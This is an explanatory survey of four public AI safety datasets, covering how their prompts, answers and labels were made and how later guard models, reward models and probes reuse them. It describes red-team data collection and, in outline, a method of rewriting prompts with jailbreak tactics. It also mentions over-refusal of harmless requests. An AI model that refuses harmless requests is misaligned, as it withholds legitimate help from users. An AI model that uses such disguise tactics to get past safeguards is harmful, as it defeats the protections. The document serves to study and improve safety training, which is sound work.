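# Reuse of a few public safety datasets in open-model alignment: HH-RLHF, BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix

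## What the four datasets contain and how each was made

A language model trained only to continue text will often help with a harmful request as readily as with a harmless one. Developers change this by training the model further on requests and answers that people have judged. These judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers of open models (models whose weights anyone can download) often take them from a few public datasets, four of which are especially common. Anthropic, an AI company, began publishing HH-RLHF in 2022. A group at Peking University released BeaverTails in 2023 and PKU-SafeRLHF in 2024. The Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington and Seoul National University, released WildGuardMix in 2024.

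Reusing the same datasets saves money and makes results easier to compare, but it may also pass the same mistakes to many models. The possible mistakes depend on who wrote each dataset's prompts, which model answered them, who judged the answers, and what instructions the judges followed.

HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF contain preference pairs, in which someone has compared two answers to the same prompt. The items in WildGuardMix have labels such as "harmful" or "refusal" instead of comparisons, and developers use them to train classifiers.

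### Basic terms

Suppose a user asks, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. How can I get some sleep?" Answer A suggests earplugs and a friendly word with the neighbour. Answer B suggests shouting over the fence until the dog is too frightened to bark. An annotator, a person paid to judge such answers, prefers A. The question, with A marked "chosen" and B marked "rejected", makes one preference pair. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes the company's own data as prompts, each with two model answers and a crowdworker's choice between them. The judgement is only relative, so if A had recommended throwing stones at the dog, B would have been marked "chosen" even though it is poor advice.

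A safety label is an absolute mark of safe or unsafe, sometimes with a harm category such as animal abuse. An annotator can label the prompt, the answer, or both together, and the results differ. For example, a red-team prompt, written to draw a harmful answer from a model, might ask, "How do I scare my neighbour's dog so badly that it never barks again?" An annotator who judges only the prompt may well call it unsafe. If the model replies that this would be cruel and suggests talking to the neighbour, an annotator who judges the prompt and answer together can call the pair safe.

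Developers train on this material in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they show the model example answers, here the question followed by answer A, and adjust its weights to make it more likely to write A. They don't use answer B in SFT.

A reward model does make use of B. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for helpfulness, and developers train it so that chosen answers score above rejected ones. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BEAVERTAILS*, used the standard Bradley–Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the training loss is

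$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts a probability of about 73% that people prefer A. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to write answers that score higher.

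A cost model scores harmfulness instead, and it learns from safety labels as well as from pairs:

$$L_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(s(y)\,C(x,y)\big)\right].$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, a convention stated explicitly in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), and $s(y)$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The second term pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and that of safe answers below it, so zero becomes the boundary between them. A wrong safety label therefore blurs the ranking and also pushes the answer's cost towards the wrong side of that boundary. With both a reward model and a cost model, a developer can raise the reward while penalising cost, a procedure called Safe RLHF.

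Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model, without a separate reward model, to raise the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of HH-RLHF, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) trained three small language models with one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, then two passes of DPO on the pairs.

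Developers also use safety labels to train guard models, which classify prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A guard model is usually placed around another model to check the user's input and the model's output before it is sent. Guard models are usually scored by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If 20 of 100 prompts are harmful and the guard flags 25, of which 15 are harmful, precision is 60%, recall is 75% and F1 is about 67%. Guard and chat models can also be too cautious. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a model declines to explain how to kill the weeds between paving stones.

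Annotator agreement measures how often people who label the same item give the same label. Say two annotators label ten answers and agree on eight, a raw agreement of 80%. If each calls half the answers safe, two coin-flippers would agree on five, so researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement that chance alone would produce. In this example kappa is 0.6. If each annotator had called nine answers in ten safe, chance alone would give 82%, and the same raw 80% would be worth nothing. Raw rates and kappas therefore do not belong on one scale.

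Low agreement alone does not show whether a dataset's label errors are random or systematic. Random errors can partly average out in a large dataset. Systematic errors go the same way on the same kind of item, and annotators who share a wrong rule will agree with one another perfectly. Two models trained on the same systematic errors may then fail on the same inputs more often than their separate error rates predict. For example, if two guard models each miss one harmful prompt in ten and their errors are independent, both should miss the same prompt about once in a hundred. If both miss the same prompt five times in a hundred, their errors are correlated.

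### HH-RLHF

The HH in HH-RLHF stands for "helpful" and "harmless". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wanted to test a training method, and they deliberately let the crowdworkers who labelled the data decide what both words meant. The workers chatted with a model through a web interface. At each turn the model gave two answers, the worker picked one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

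Workers did one of two tasks. On the helpfulness task, they asked for help with any task that can be done through text and picked the more helpful and honest answer. On the red-team task, which was headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things" on their screen, they tried to provoke the model into harmful output and picked the *more harmful* answer. Bai and colleagues gave them no definition of harm, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking.

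Because workers chose the worse answer in the harmlessness conversations, the preferred answer in each pair is the one they passed over. It may be harmful too, as Chehbouni and colleagues later found in many cases. Each turn also builds on the worse of the two previous answers, so a pair from late in a conversation follows a history of bad replies, whereas the helpfulness conversations improve as they go. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that workers could fully exploit the model's weaknesses, but they came to regret its effect on training. They believed that the difference between the two kinds of conversation had made it hard to train one model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let workers steer towards the better answer.

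The workers came from two online labour platforms, Amazon's MTurk and Upwork. About 30 "select" workers received tasks regularly, and the MTurk workers among them produced 80–85% of the comparisons in a typical week. A second group of MTurk workers received mainly red-team tasks, on a less regular schedule. At the start, roughly 20 prolific workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers decided whom to keep by reading their dialogues for sophistication and variety, and did not filter workers by label quality. The interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred an answer. The researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally.

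Almost all the answers came from Anthropic's own models with 52 billion parameters, in three phases:

- A "base" phase used a model trained to behave as though it had a helpful, honest and harmless example dialogue in front of it. It gave 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-team comparisons.
- A "rejection sampling" phase drew several answers at a time, usually 16, and used a preference model to select among them. It gave 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 red-team comparisons.
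- An "online" phase used models that had already gone through RLHF, with updates about once a week. It gave 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-team comparisons.

In total, there are about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons (73%) and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons (27%). Chehbouni and colleagues found the same helpful share, around 73%, in the public dataset. Nearly all the harmlessness data comes from people red-teaming one early model. The improved models of the later phases contributed only helpfulness data, apart from 2,000 red-team comparisons in the middle phase.

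Bai and colleagues reported weak agreement between labelers. Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of a sample of some 320 comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50%. The team called this poor compared with similar projects, but suspected that the sample was unlucky, because its preference model also scored several points lower there than on the full test set. The usual remedy, checking each worker against reference labels, did not suit open-ended conversations. When workers reviewed one another, those who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, even though the researchers most wanted those conversations.

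When the paper appeared, only the helpfulness data was public, with the harmlessness data promised for later. Both parts are now public, including about 42,000 harmlessness conversations. The dataset has no harm categories or severity ratings, so it doesn't mark a prompt about a violent crime as more serious than one about a silly prank.

### BeaverTails

Ji and colleagues built BeaverTails to supply the labels that HH-RLHF lacks. They began with more than 28,000 red-team prompts from earlier collections, chiefly Anthropic's red-team data and a set made for testing Chinese language models. BeaverTails therefore has prompt overlap with Anthropic's data, meaning that some prompts are the same or nearly the same in both. The team kept only the opening question of each dialogue and added context where a question seemed too short or incomplete. Prompts average about 14 words.

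Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions, answered each prompt several times. The team set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the wording is, to a high value of 1.5 so that the answers would differ. Alpaca-7B had little protection against harmful requests, and annotators marked more than half of its answers unsafe.

Annotation ran in two stages. In the first, an annotator checked each question-answer pair against 14 harm categories, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm and animal abuse, and labelled the pair "safe" only if it posed no risk in any of them. In the second, an annotator ranked several labelled answers to one prompt, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Every safe answer had to rank above every unsafe one for harmlessness. For helpfulness, annotators had to set law and morality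 aside and judge only whether the answer did what the prompt asked. In the barking dog example, a detailed plan for frightening the dog would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness.

The written guide for annotators is far more specific than any instructions Anthropic's red-teamers received, and some of its rules are debatable. Answers on controversial topics must stay neutral, and a strong opinion makes them unsafe, except on settled moral questions. A false statement counts as unsafe only if it touches personal safety, law or morality, so an invented account of a foreign election counts as safe. Answers must refuse requests for private details, even about the user's own relatives. The guide classifies encouraging people to join demonstrations as violence and incitement. Annotators who follow such rules produce consistent labels, so a developer who disagrees with a rule will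 find the labels systematically wrong.

The 70 annotators worked full-time for a Chinese company, AIJet Data, which chose them from a pool of about 200. Each had to match the research team's answers on at least 90% of a test. The company checked each batch, then the researchers drew a sample of at least 10% and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sample. The researchers rejected every batch in the first two weeks. At that time, annotators judged safety and ranked answers in a single step, and they disagreed with the researchers about whether factually wrong answers are harmful and how a model should handle subjects such as gun control. Splitting the work into two stages raised agreement in these checks by about 15%, and over two months the rate rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

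The team published two releases, whose names invite misreading:

- BeaverTails-30k holds 30,207 question-answer pairs on 7,774 prompts, with 30,144 preference pairs for each of the two rankings. A single annotator labelled each question-answer pair, so the release offers no way to measure agreement on the labels.
- BeaverTails-330k holds 333,963 *annotations*, not that many distinct items. It covers 99,734 question-answer pairs on 16,851 prompts, with an average of 3.34 annotations per pair from different people, and 361,903 preference pairs for each ranking.

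Repeated annotation in the larger release allowed Ji and colleagues to report how often annotators agreed with one another: 81.68% on the safety label, 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness. These figures are compatible with the 88–92% from the batch checks, which measured how closely reviewed work matched the researchers' own standard. Even after training on one detailed guide, annotators often disagreed when ranking two answers. If the figures count pairs of annotators, the two preference rates are about a quarter of the way from chance to full agreement, roughly the same as Anthropic's 63%. The harmlessness figure is more surprising because the safe-above-unsafe rule settles the order whenever the two answers have different safety labels. Agreement on pairs with the same label was probably lower still.

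### PKU-SafeRLHF

A year later the Peking University group, with researchers from the company Infinigence-AI, built a successor, PKU-SafeRLHF. Models wrote 77.6% of its 44,600 prompts. Alpaca3-70B, a large Llama model that the team had fine-tuned, wrote 63.6%, and WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, a model without the usual refusals, wrote 14.0%. For each harm category, Ji and colleagues drafted safety guidelines and selected 30 example prompts. They then had the model write three new questions of increasing severity, each violating a guideline. In a further pass, Alpaca3-70B invented a reason someone might ask the question and added it to the prompt, which raised the average length from 18.5 tokens (word fragments) in BeaverTails to 28.1.

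The answers in PKU-SafeRLHF were generated by three Alpaca models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, built on successive generations of Llama. The team chose this size so that university groups could afford to repeat the training. They had learned from BeaverTails that high temperatures can produce garbled text, so for each prompt they kept one answer from a model, generated ten more, and chose from those a readable one that differed from the first. They report that the share of garbled or unclear answers was 32% lower than in BeaverTails. The exact settings are unclear because the main text describes the first answer as generated with default parameters, while an appendix gives a temperature of 1.5. The 265,000 question-answer pairs come to about six per prompt, which is consistent with two answers from each model.

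The safety label again applies to question and answer together, now with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived, and people can recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law and requires professional or government intervention. Severe harm affects whole groups and requires national or international resources. The guide's privacy examples are accidentally revealing a friend's contact details (minor), disclosing health or financial records (moderate) and a breach that exposes millions of people (severe). Some categories lack a level, such as copyright, which has no severe harm, and human trafficking, which has no minor harm. The categories also overlap, with a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that annotators labelled some pairs inconsistently.

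The 166,800 preference items come in two kinds. In dual-preference data, annotators rank two answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, as in BeaverTails. In single-preference data, they weigh both qualities at once and give one overall preference. Both kinds cover shared question-answer pairs, so researchers can test which kind trains better models.

A team of 28 full-time annotators worked with AI to label the data. Ji and colleagues credit this collaboration with higher consistency than in BeaverTails, but their claim is not an agreement rate, so it can't be compared directly with 81.68% or 60.91%. Consistency is also easier to raise than accuracy, because annotators who see the same AI judgement may adopt it whether or not it is right.

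The group also offers indirect evidence of quality. It fine-tuned the three Alpaca models on each of the two datasets and compared the results head to head. The models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF won 80.86% to 90.25% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 86.50% to 92.33% on harmlessness. Those margins are large, but the datasets differ in prompts, answering models, text quality and labels, so the experiment cannot show that better labelling produced the gain.

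### WildGuardMix

In *WILDGUARD*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built WildGuardMix solely to train and test a guard model, also called WildGuard. The model classifies whether a prompt is harmful, whether an answer is harmful, and whether an answer is a refusal. Refusals need their own label because a useful reply and an over-refusal can both be harmless, and a safety label does not distinguish them.

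The training part, WildGuardTrain, has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with an answer. About 87% of the items are synthetic, according to a tally of the paper's figures by source. Another 11% are prompts that annotators wrote for earlier datasets, including HH-RLHF, and the remaining 2% are prompts from logs of real chatbot conversations.

Each synthetic prompt is either harmful or benign, and either direct or disguised. The direct harmful prompts cover 13 risk categories, grouped under privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4 wrote benign counterparts, some of which only look dangerous and some of which discuss sensitive subjects in an acceptable way. To disguise prompts, Rao and colleagues used a method that collects jailbreak tactics (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) from real chat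 logs, picks two to seven at random and rewrites a direct prompt using them. They rewrote benign prompts the same way, so that a guard model cannot simply rely on disguise as a sign of harm.

For the answers, the team sent prompts to a range of models, each time with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled the results on all three questions, and the researchers recategorized items whose label did not match the intended one. To check GPT-4's labels, they had people label a sample of 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 92% of items for prompt harm, 95% for refusal and 82% for response harm. Rao and colleagues take this as confirmation of high quality. For response harm, though, GPT-4 disagreed with the human majority on nearly one item in five, and the training data relies on GPT-4's labels. The labels for prompts from real chat logs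 came from another OpenAI product, the Moderation API.

For the test part, WildGuardTest, three human annotators independently judged each of 1,725 prompt-answer pairs on the three questions, and could answer "unsure". The researchers took the majority label and removed items on which no two annotators agreed. They then ran GPT-4 over the set and rechecked the items where its label differed from the human one. This check could not catch mistakes that GPT-4 and the annotators shared. The paper reports 5,299 labelled items in the finished test set, but three labels for each of 1,725 pairs would make only 5,175.

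WildGuard reports a Fleiss' kappa (a version of the statistic for more than two annotators) of 0.55 for prompt harm, 0.72 for refusal and 0.50 for response harm. Most of the difference between these values and the 81.68% agreement in BeaverTails comes from the scale, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. With a split of 45% safe and 55% unsafe, two people labelling at random would agree about 51% of the time, so the BeaverTails rate corresponds to a kappa of about 0.63, again assuming it counts pairs of annotators. The remaining gap may come from the material, since many WildGuard prompts disguise their purpose. Agreement was highest on refusal, as one might expect, because that label describes what a response does rather than how harmful it is.

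The sizes and agreement figures in the table are those reported by each dataset's makers, except for the HH-RLHF totals and the share of synthetic items in WildGuardMix, which are sums of the makers' numbers.

| | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Crowdworkers in live chats | Earlier red-team collections | 77.6% model-written | About 87% of training items synthetic; the rest from older datasets and chat logs |
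| Answers | Anthropic models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters | Alpaca-7B | Three Alpaca models of 7–8 billion parameters | Several models, instructed to refuse or to comply |
| Judges | Crowdworkers from MTurk and Upwork | 70 full-time annotators | 28 full-time annotators with AI | Training: mainly GPT-4 for synthetic answers. Test: three annotators per item |
| Instruction on harm | No definition; pick the more harmful answer | 14 categories, question and answer together | 19 categories and three severity levels, question and answer together | 13 categories; separate labels for prompt harm, response harm and refusal |
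| Preference pairs | About 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | 361,903 for each of helpfulness and harmlessness (330k release) | 166,800 items, dual and single | None |
| Safety labels | None | 333,963 annotations on 99,734 question-answer pairs (330k release) | 265,000 question-answer pairs | 86,759 training items and 5,299 test items |
| Agreement | About 63% (researchers with crowdworkers) | 81.68% safety, 62.39% helpfulness, 60.91% harmlessness (among annotators) | Described as more consistent than BeaverTails | Test set, Fleiss' kappa: 0.55 prompt harm, 0.50 response harm, 0.72 refusal |

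## Where the datasets recur, and which prompts they share

In 2024, Chehbouni and colleagues found more than 1,000 citations of HH-RLHF, the oldest of the four datasets, and more than 200 models whose developers said they had trained on it. People often use such counts to judge how far a public dataset has spread. HH-RLHF is clearly well known, but neither count is a good estimate of how many models have learned from it.

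### What citations and model counts miss

The 200 models come from Hugging Face, the website where most developers of open models publish them. Developers can name the datasets they used when they upload a model, and the site then lists the model under each of those datasets. These lists undercount use because some developers don't name their datasets and others don't publish their models there. Developers who train on a mixture of datasets may name only the mixture.

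Data can also reach a model indirectly, through a reward model. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and other data. They then trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, on scores from this reward model and a second one for helpfulness. The chat model learned from the judgements in both datasets, yet a list of its own training data need not include either. The count may be too high in a few cases, because a developer can upload one model in several compressed versions and each upload appears separately.

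Citation counts mostly overstate how often a dataset is reused. Bai and colleagues presented HH-RLHF in the same paper as a training method, so researchers who use only the method cite that paper too. Others cite the dataset to explain why they avoided it. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe a guard model they built for the gaming company Roblox. They mention HH-RLHF as a common starting point for synthetic prompts, and argue that starting from existing datasets limits variety.

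Some papers that probably use PKU-SafeRLHF cite the Peking University group's earlier paper on the Safe RLHF method as the source of the data. Nandwana and colleagues do this when they test their guard model on a dataset they call SafeRLHF. They describe it as having several harm categories and severity levels, which fits PKU-SafeRLHF. Jiang and colleagues cite the same method paper for 83,000 preference pairs, about half the number in PKU-SafeRLHF. A count of citations to the PKU-SafeRLHF paper would miss Nandwana and colleagues.

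Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 of the papers that cite Bai and colleagues, choosing those that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant based on factors including citations, venue and date. For each paper, they recorded why the authors cited the work, whether they used the data, and what field they worked in. Fewer than half of the papers were about safety. Most authors used the data to compare algorithms that learn from preferences, or cited the work as background on human feedback.

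A researcher with a new variant of DPO needs preference pairs that other researchers have already used, so that the results can be compared. Chehbouni and colleagues chose DPO for their own experiments partly because earlier work had reported that it beat other methods on HH-RLHF. The models trained in studies like these are often by-products that the researchers may never release. A large number of citations is therefore weak evidence that many teams relied on HH-RLHF to make a model safe.

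The survey's ranking biases it towards prominent papers, and Chehbouni and colleagues acknowledge that they may have left out less cited or less recent work. A developer who fine-tunes an open model on HH-RLHF without writing a paper would not appear.

The survey team also searched each paper for words such as "trade-off", "balance" and "tax" to see how authors described the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Half of the papers mentioned it, usually as a loss of helpfulness that comes with safety. Bai and colleagues had presented it as a limitation of their dataset. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that later authors use the trade-off to excuse unrelated failures, such as refusing a harmless question because it names an ethnic group. Authors can adopt the belief in a trade-off from Bai and colleagues' paper without training on its data.

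### Models that train on the data

Developers' own accounts of their training data are better evidence, though many developers do not provide them. Of the eleven moderation tools that Rao and colleagues compared in 2024, only their own WildGuard, BeaverDam (the guard model from the BeaverTails project) and NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard had public training data. The other eight did not, including Meta's Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2, whose weights were public, and OpenAI's Moderation API and GPT-4. Nandwana and colleagues complain that the training data for Google's ShieldGemma is not public either. Developers with closed data may have used public prompts too, so the models whose data can be traced are not a fair sample of all guard models.

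Roblox's guard model is one of the best documented. Nandwana and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 384,233 examples, including 99,481 from BeaverTails, 86,717 from WildGuardMix and 24,204 from NVIDIA's Aegis data. The remaining 45% were synthetic examples based on Roblox's own rules. The BeaverTails examples amount to nearly all of the distinct question-answer pairs in that dataset's larger release. Some other developers convert all labels to one scheme, but the team kept each dataset's original labels and categories, which preserves the annotators' mistakes as well as their distinctions.

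Jiang and colleagues relied on the public data even more heavily. Their reward model takes a written safety policy as input along with the conversation, so a developer can change the policy without retraining. For training, they had language models write new rules for existing conversations, which were left unchanged. A new rule might make a previously safe answer unsafe, or it might be a stricter or looser version of an existing category. Of the roughly 924,000 training examples, all but the 15,000 from Aegis 2.0 come from BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and the Safe-RLHF data. BeaverTails and its rewritten-policy version account for 515,000. Since the larger BeaverTails release has fewer than 100,000 distinct question-answer pairs, the model must have been trained on many of them several times under different policies.

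Smaller classifiers use the same sources. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) introduces a family of guard models, some with fewer than 100 million parameters, for developers who need fast checks that need little compute. Stepanov and Smechov trained the models on synthetic data and portions of the Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix training sets, then tested them on BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix, among others. They also describe two other guard models that build on WildGuardMix. PolyGuard's training data expands it to 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, and AprielGuard's combines it with jailbreak prompts from the web and the Salad-Bench benchmark.

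The Allen Institute built WildGuardMix to train a classifier, but *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a standard dataset for teaching refusals through supervised fine-tuning, alongside the institute's WildJailbreak dataset and the SFT mixture for its Tülu 3 models. To measure how repetitive the answers were, Liu and colleagues calculated the share of two-token sequences that were distinct. It was 15.2% for WildGuardMix, 10.3% for the Tülu 3 mixture and 4.8% for WildJailbreak, compared with 20.5% for ordinary instruction data. Their introduction gives 4.8% as the average of the three safety datasets, but that is the figure for WildJailbreak alone, and the average is about 10%. By this measure, the answers in WildGuardMix are much closer to ordinary data than the 4.8% figure suggests.

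Liu and colleagues also report roughly 100,000 answers in each dataset, but WildGuardTrain has only 37,976 prompts with an answer. Unless the 100,000 figure is very rough, most of the WildGuardTrain answers they measured must come from outside the original release, probably from models answering the prompts that had none. Developers who reuse a dataset this way keep its prompts but introduce new answers with their own faults.

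*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a study with an author from Anthropic, reuses material from all four dataset families. Wu and Wei studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to detect harmful content. They wanted to predict a probe's performance from the size of the language model and the number of labelled examples. On some public datasets the probes were nearly perfect after 32 examples, and on others the examples ran out before performance levelled off. Wu and Wei therefore built six larger datasets, four of which consist largely of reworked public safety data.

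For one probe, Wu and Wei took items and their category labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and two versions of Aegis. Each item appears once with a harm category that it violates according to its labels and once with a category that it does not, and the probe has to tell the two apart. PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails supply 79% of the 1.5 million rows. For BeaverTails, Wu and Wei counted a category as a violation only if most annotators had ticked it, and used it as a contrast only if none had. They could do this because the larger BeaverTails release includes repeated annotations. For PKU-SafeRLHF, they had to use the listed categories as given.

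The other three datasets start from requests alone. Wu and Wei collected 183,660 requests from public sources, including Anthropic's red-team data, BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. Anthropic's model Claude then rewrote each one as a real person might type it, and wrote a harmless version with most of the same words. For example, a BeaverTails question about making counterfeit money became a question about which printer can produce passable twenty-pound notes. In the harmless version, the notes are stage money.

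The table lists these cases, along with the small models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained for their audit and a model that Ji and colleagues trained with BeaverTails.

| Model or classifier | Training data | Role of the data | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B, OPT 2.7B (audit models) | HH-RLHF | SFT, then preference training with DPO | Chehbouni and colleagues |
| Alpaca-7B, further trained | BeaverTails (30k release) | Preference training, through a reward model and a cost model | Ji and colleagues |
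| BeaverDam | BeaverTails | Guard training | Ji and colleagues |
| WildGuard | WildGuardTrain, including prompts from HH-RLHF | Guard training; BeaverTails and SafeRLHF as tests | Rao and colleagues |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, Aegis, synthetic data | Guard training; BeaverTails, WildGuardMix and SafeRLHF also as tests | Nandwana and colleagues |
| Configurable safety reward model | BeaverTails, WildGuardMix, Safe-RLHF, Aegis 2.0 | Training of one model as both classifier and reward model; the first three also as tests | Jiang and colleagues |
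| Opir | Parts of WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, synthetic data | Guard training; BeaverTails, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix as tests | Stepanov and Smechov |
| PolyGuard | Multilingual expansion of WildGuardMix | Guard training | Stepanov and Smechov |
| AprielGuard | WildGuardMix, Salad-Bench, jailbreak prompts | Guard training | Stepanov and Smechov |
| Safety probes for 20 models | Material from all four families, Aegis and many others | Probe training and tests | Wu and Wei |
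| Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2 | Not public | Unknown | Rao and colleagues |
| ShieldGemma | Not public | Unknown | Nandwana and colleagues |

WildGuardMix appears most often, nearly always in guard training. HH-RLHF appears by name only in the audit and in the row for WildGuard. Guard models need absolute labels, so they don't use the preferences of Anthropic's crowdworkers, though HH-RLHF's prompts do play a part.

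### How prompts pass from one dataset to another

The name HH-RLHF covers two collections, the preference pairs and a set of red-team conversations that Anthropic published separately. Papers vary in how clearly they distinguish the two. Rao and colleagues cite them as separate datasets, Wu and Wei call the second one "HH-RLHF red team", and Nandwana and colleagues describe the BeaverTails prompts simply as derived from HH-RLHF.

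BeaverTails drew mainly on the red-team collection but took only the opening questions, so it has the topics and phrasing of Anthropic's red-teamers without their preferences. If those red-teamers never asked about a certain kind of harm, BeaverTails will probably have few questions about it too. A careless choice between two answers in HH-RLHF cannot carry over to BeaverTails.

WildGuardTrain borrowed more selectively. Rao and colleagues included 9,491 prompts that people had written for earlier datasets, from four places:

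- 6,000 harmless prompts from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF
- 149 prompts from the harmlessness half
- 3,099 HH-RLHF prompts that make up the training set of Aegis, of which 1,997 are harmful
- 243 prompts from Anthropic's red-team collection, which the makers of a dataset called Safety-Tuned LLaMAs had already reused

All 9,491 prompts originally came from Anthropic, two of the groups through an intermediate dataset. GPT-4 relabeled them, so the labels contain GPT-4's mistakes instead of any from the earlier labeling.

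HH-RLHF supplies about 31% of the 23,869 harmless prompt-only items that Nandwana and colleagues count in WildGuard's training data, and about 9% of the 24,914 harmful ones. Most of the harmless prompts taken from HH-RLHF come from its helpfulness half, where Chehbouni and colleagues found conversations about cooking, history and holidays. A guard model trained on many harmless prompts of this kind may be less confident in classifying a nurse's question about overdoses.

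Without the 6,000 helpfulness prompts and the Aegis group, the same figures leave 392 prompts, all from Anthropic's harmlessness or red-team conversations. By subtraction, GPT-4 labelled 259 of them, about two thirds, harmless. This is plausible because Chehbouni and colleagues found that some red-team questions in HH-RLHF, such as whether time flows only forward, would not lead any model to say something harmful. People who reuse a red-team collection and assume that every prompt in it is harmful will therefore mislabel some of them.

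PKU-SafeRLHF has the weakest connection to Anthropic, since models wrote more than three quarters of its prompts. The other 10,000 or so, less than a quarter of the total, came from other sources. Some of these may be reused from BeaverTails or Anthropic, since Stepanov and Smechov describe the dataset as an extension of BeaverTails.

These connections make Anthropic's prompts hard to avoid, even deliberately. Nandwana and colleagues decided against starting their synthetic prompts from HH-RLHF, and had a model write new ones from Roblox's policies. But 26% of their training examples are BeaverTails answers, mainly to questions from Anthropic's red-team collection. WildGuardMix contributes its 9,491 borrowed prompts, and the team reports that Aegis also includes prompts from HH-RLHF. The same question could therefore appear in the Roblox data three times, labeled once each by the Peking University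 group's annotators, GPT-4 and the Aegis annotators. The team kept the original labels, so the three might disagree.

Near-duplicates are harder to find than exact copies. Ji and colleagues added context to questions that seemed too short, so a search for identical text would not link the longer BeaverTails question to Anthropic's original. Wu and Wei removed exact duplicates from their collection, but they drew on both Anthropic's red-team data and BeaverTails, so near-duplicates could remain. After Claude has rewritten both versions of a question, even a search for similar wording may miss the match. Many of the public requests that went into the data are on record. But the collection script no longer exists for 17 of the sources, including Anthropic's red-team data and the other three families, so nobody can now check exactly how Wu and Wei chose those requests.

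### How many independent sources there are

Wu and Wei report 31 public sources for their harmful requests, but the list includes two samples each from Anthropic's red-team data and BeaverTails. Counting each collection once leaves 29. Of the 474,445 request pairs with a traceable source, about 26% come from the four dataset families. Another 6% come from Aegis and PolyGuard's data, which contain prompts from HH-RLHF or build on WildGuardMix. A further 30% come from WildJailbreak, whose disguised prompts were made with the same method as those in WildGuardMix. In total, about 60% of the pairs come from a small group of related datasets.

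A developer who counts a dataset's items will also overestimate how many different requests a model has seen, because many items reuse or rewrite the same prompts. Each prompt in the larger BeaverTails release appears about twenty times on average. In WildGuardTrain, 35,642 of the items with an answer come from 17,821 prompts, each paired with one refusal and one compliant answer. Many of the disguised prompts are rewritten versions of direct ones.

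Prompts in a mixture of the four datasets come mainly from three sources. Anthropic's crowdworkers and red-teamers wrote those in HH-RLHF and most of those in BeaverTails. Models working from the Peking University group's guidelines wrote most of those in PKU-SafeRLHF. The Allen Institute's pipeline of language models produced most of those in WildGuardMix. Smaller numbers come from a Chinese test set that BeaverTails also used and from logs of real chats.

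The judgements also come from three main sources, but the datasets group differently. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged HH-RLHF, and GPT-4 labelled most of the training data for WildGuardMix. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF used separate teams of annotators, but one research group wrote the guidelines for both. If that group takes a debatable view of political content or privacy, it could affect the labels in both datasets, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

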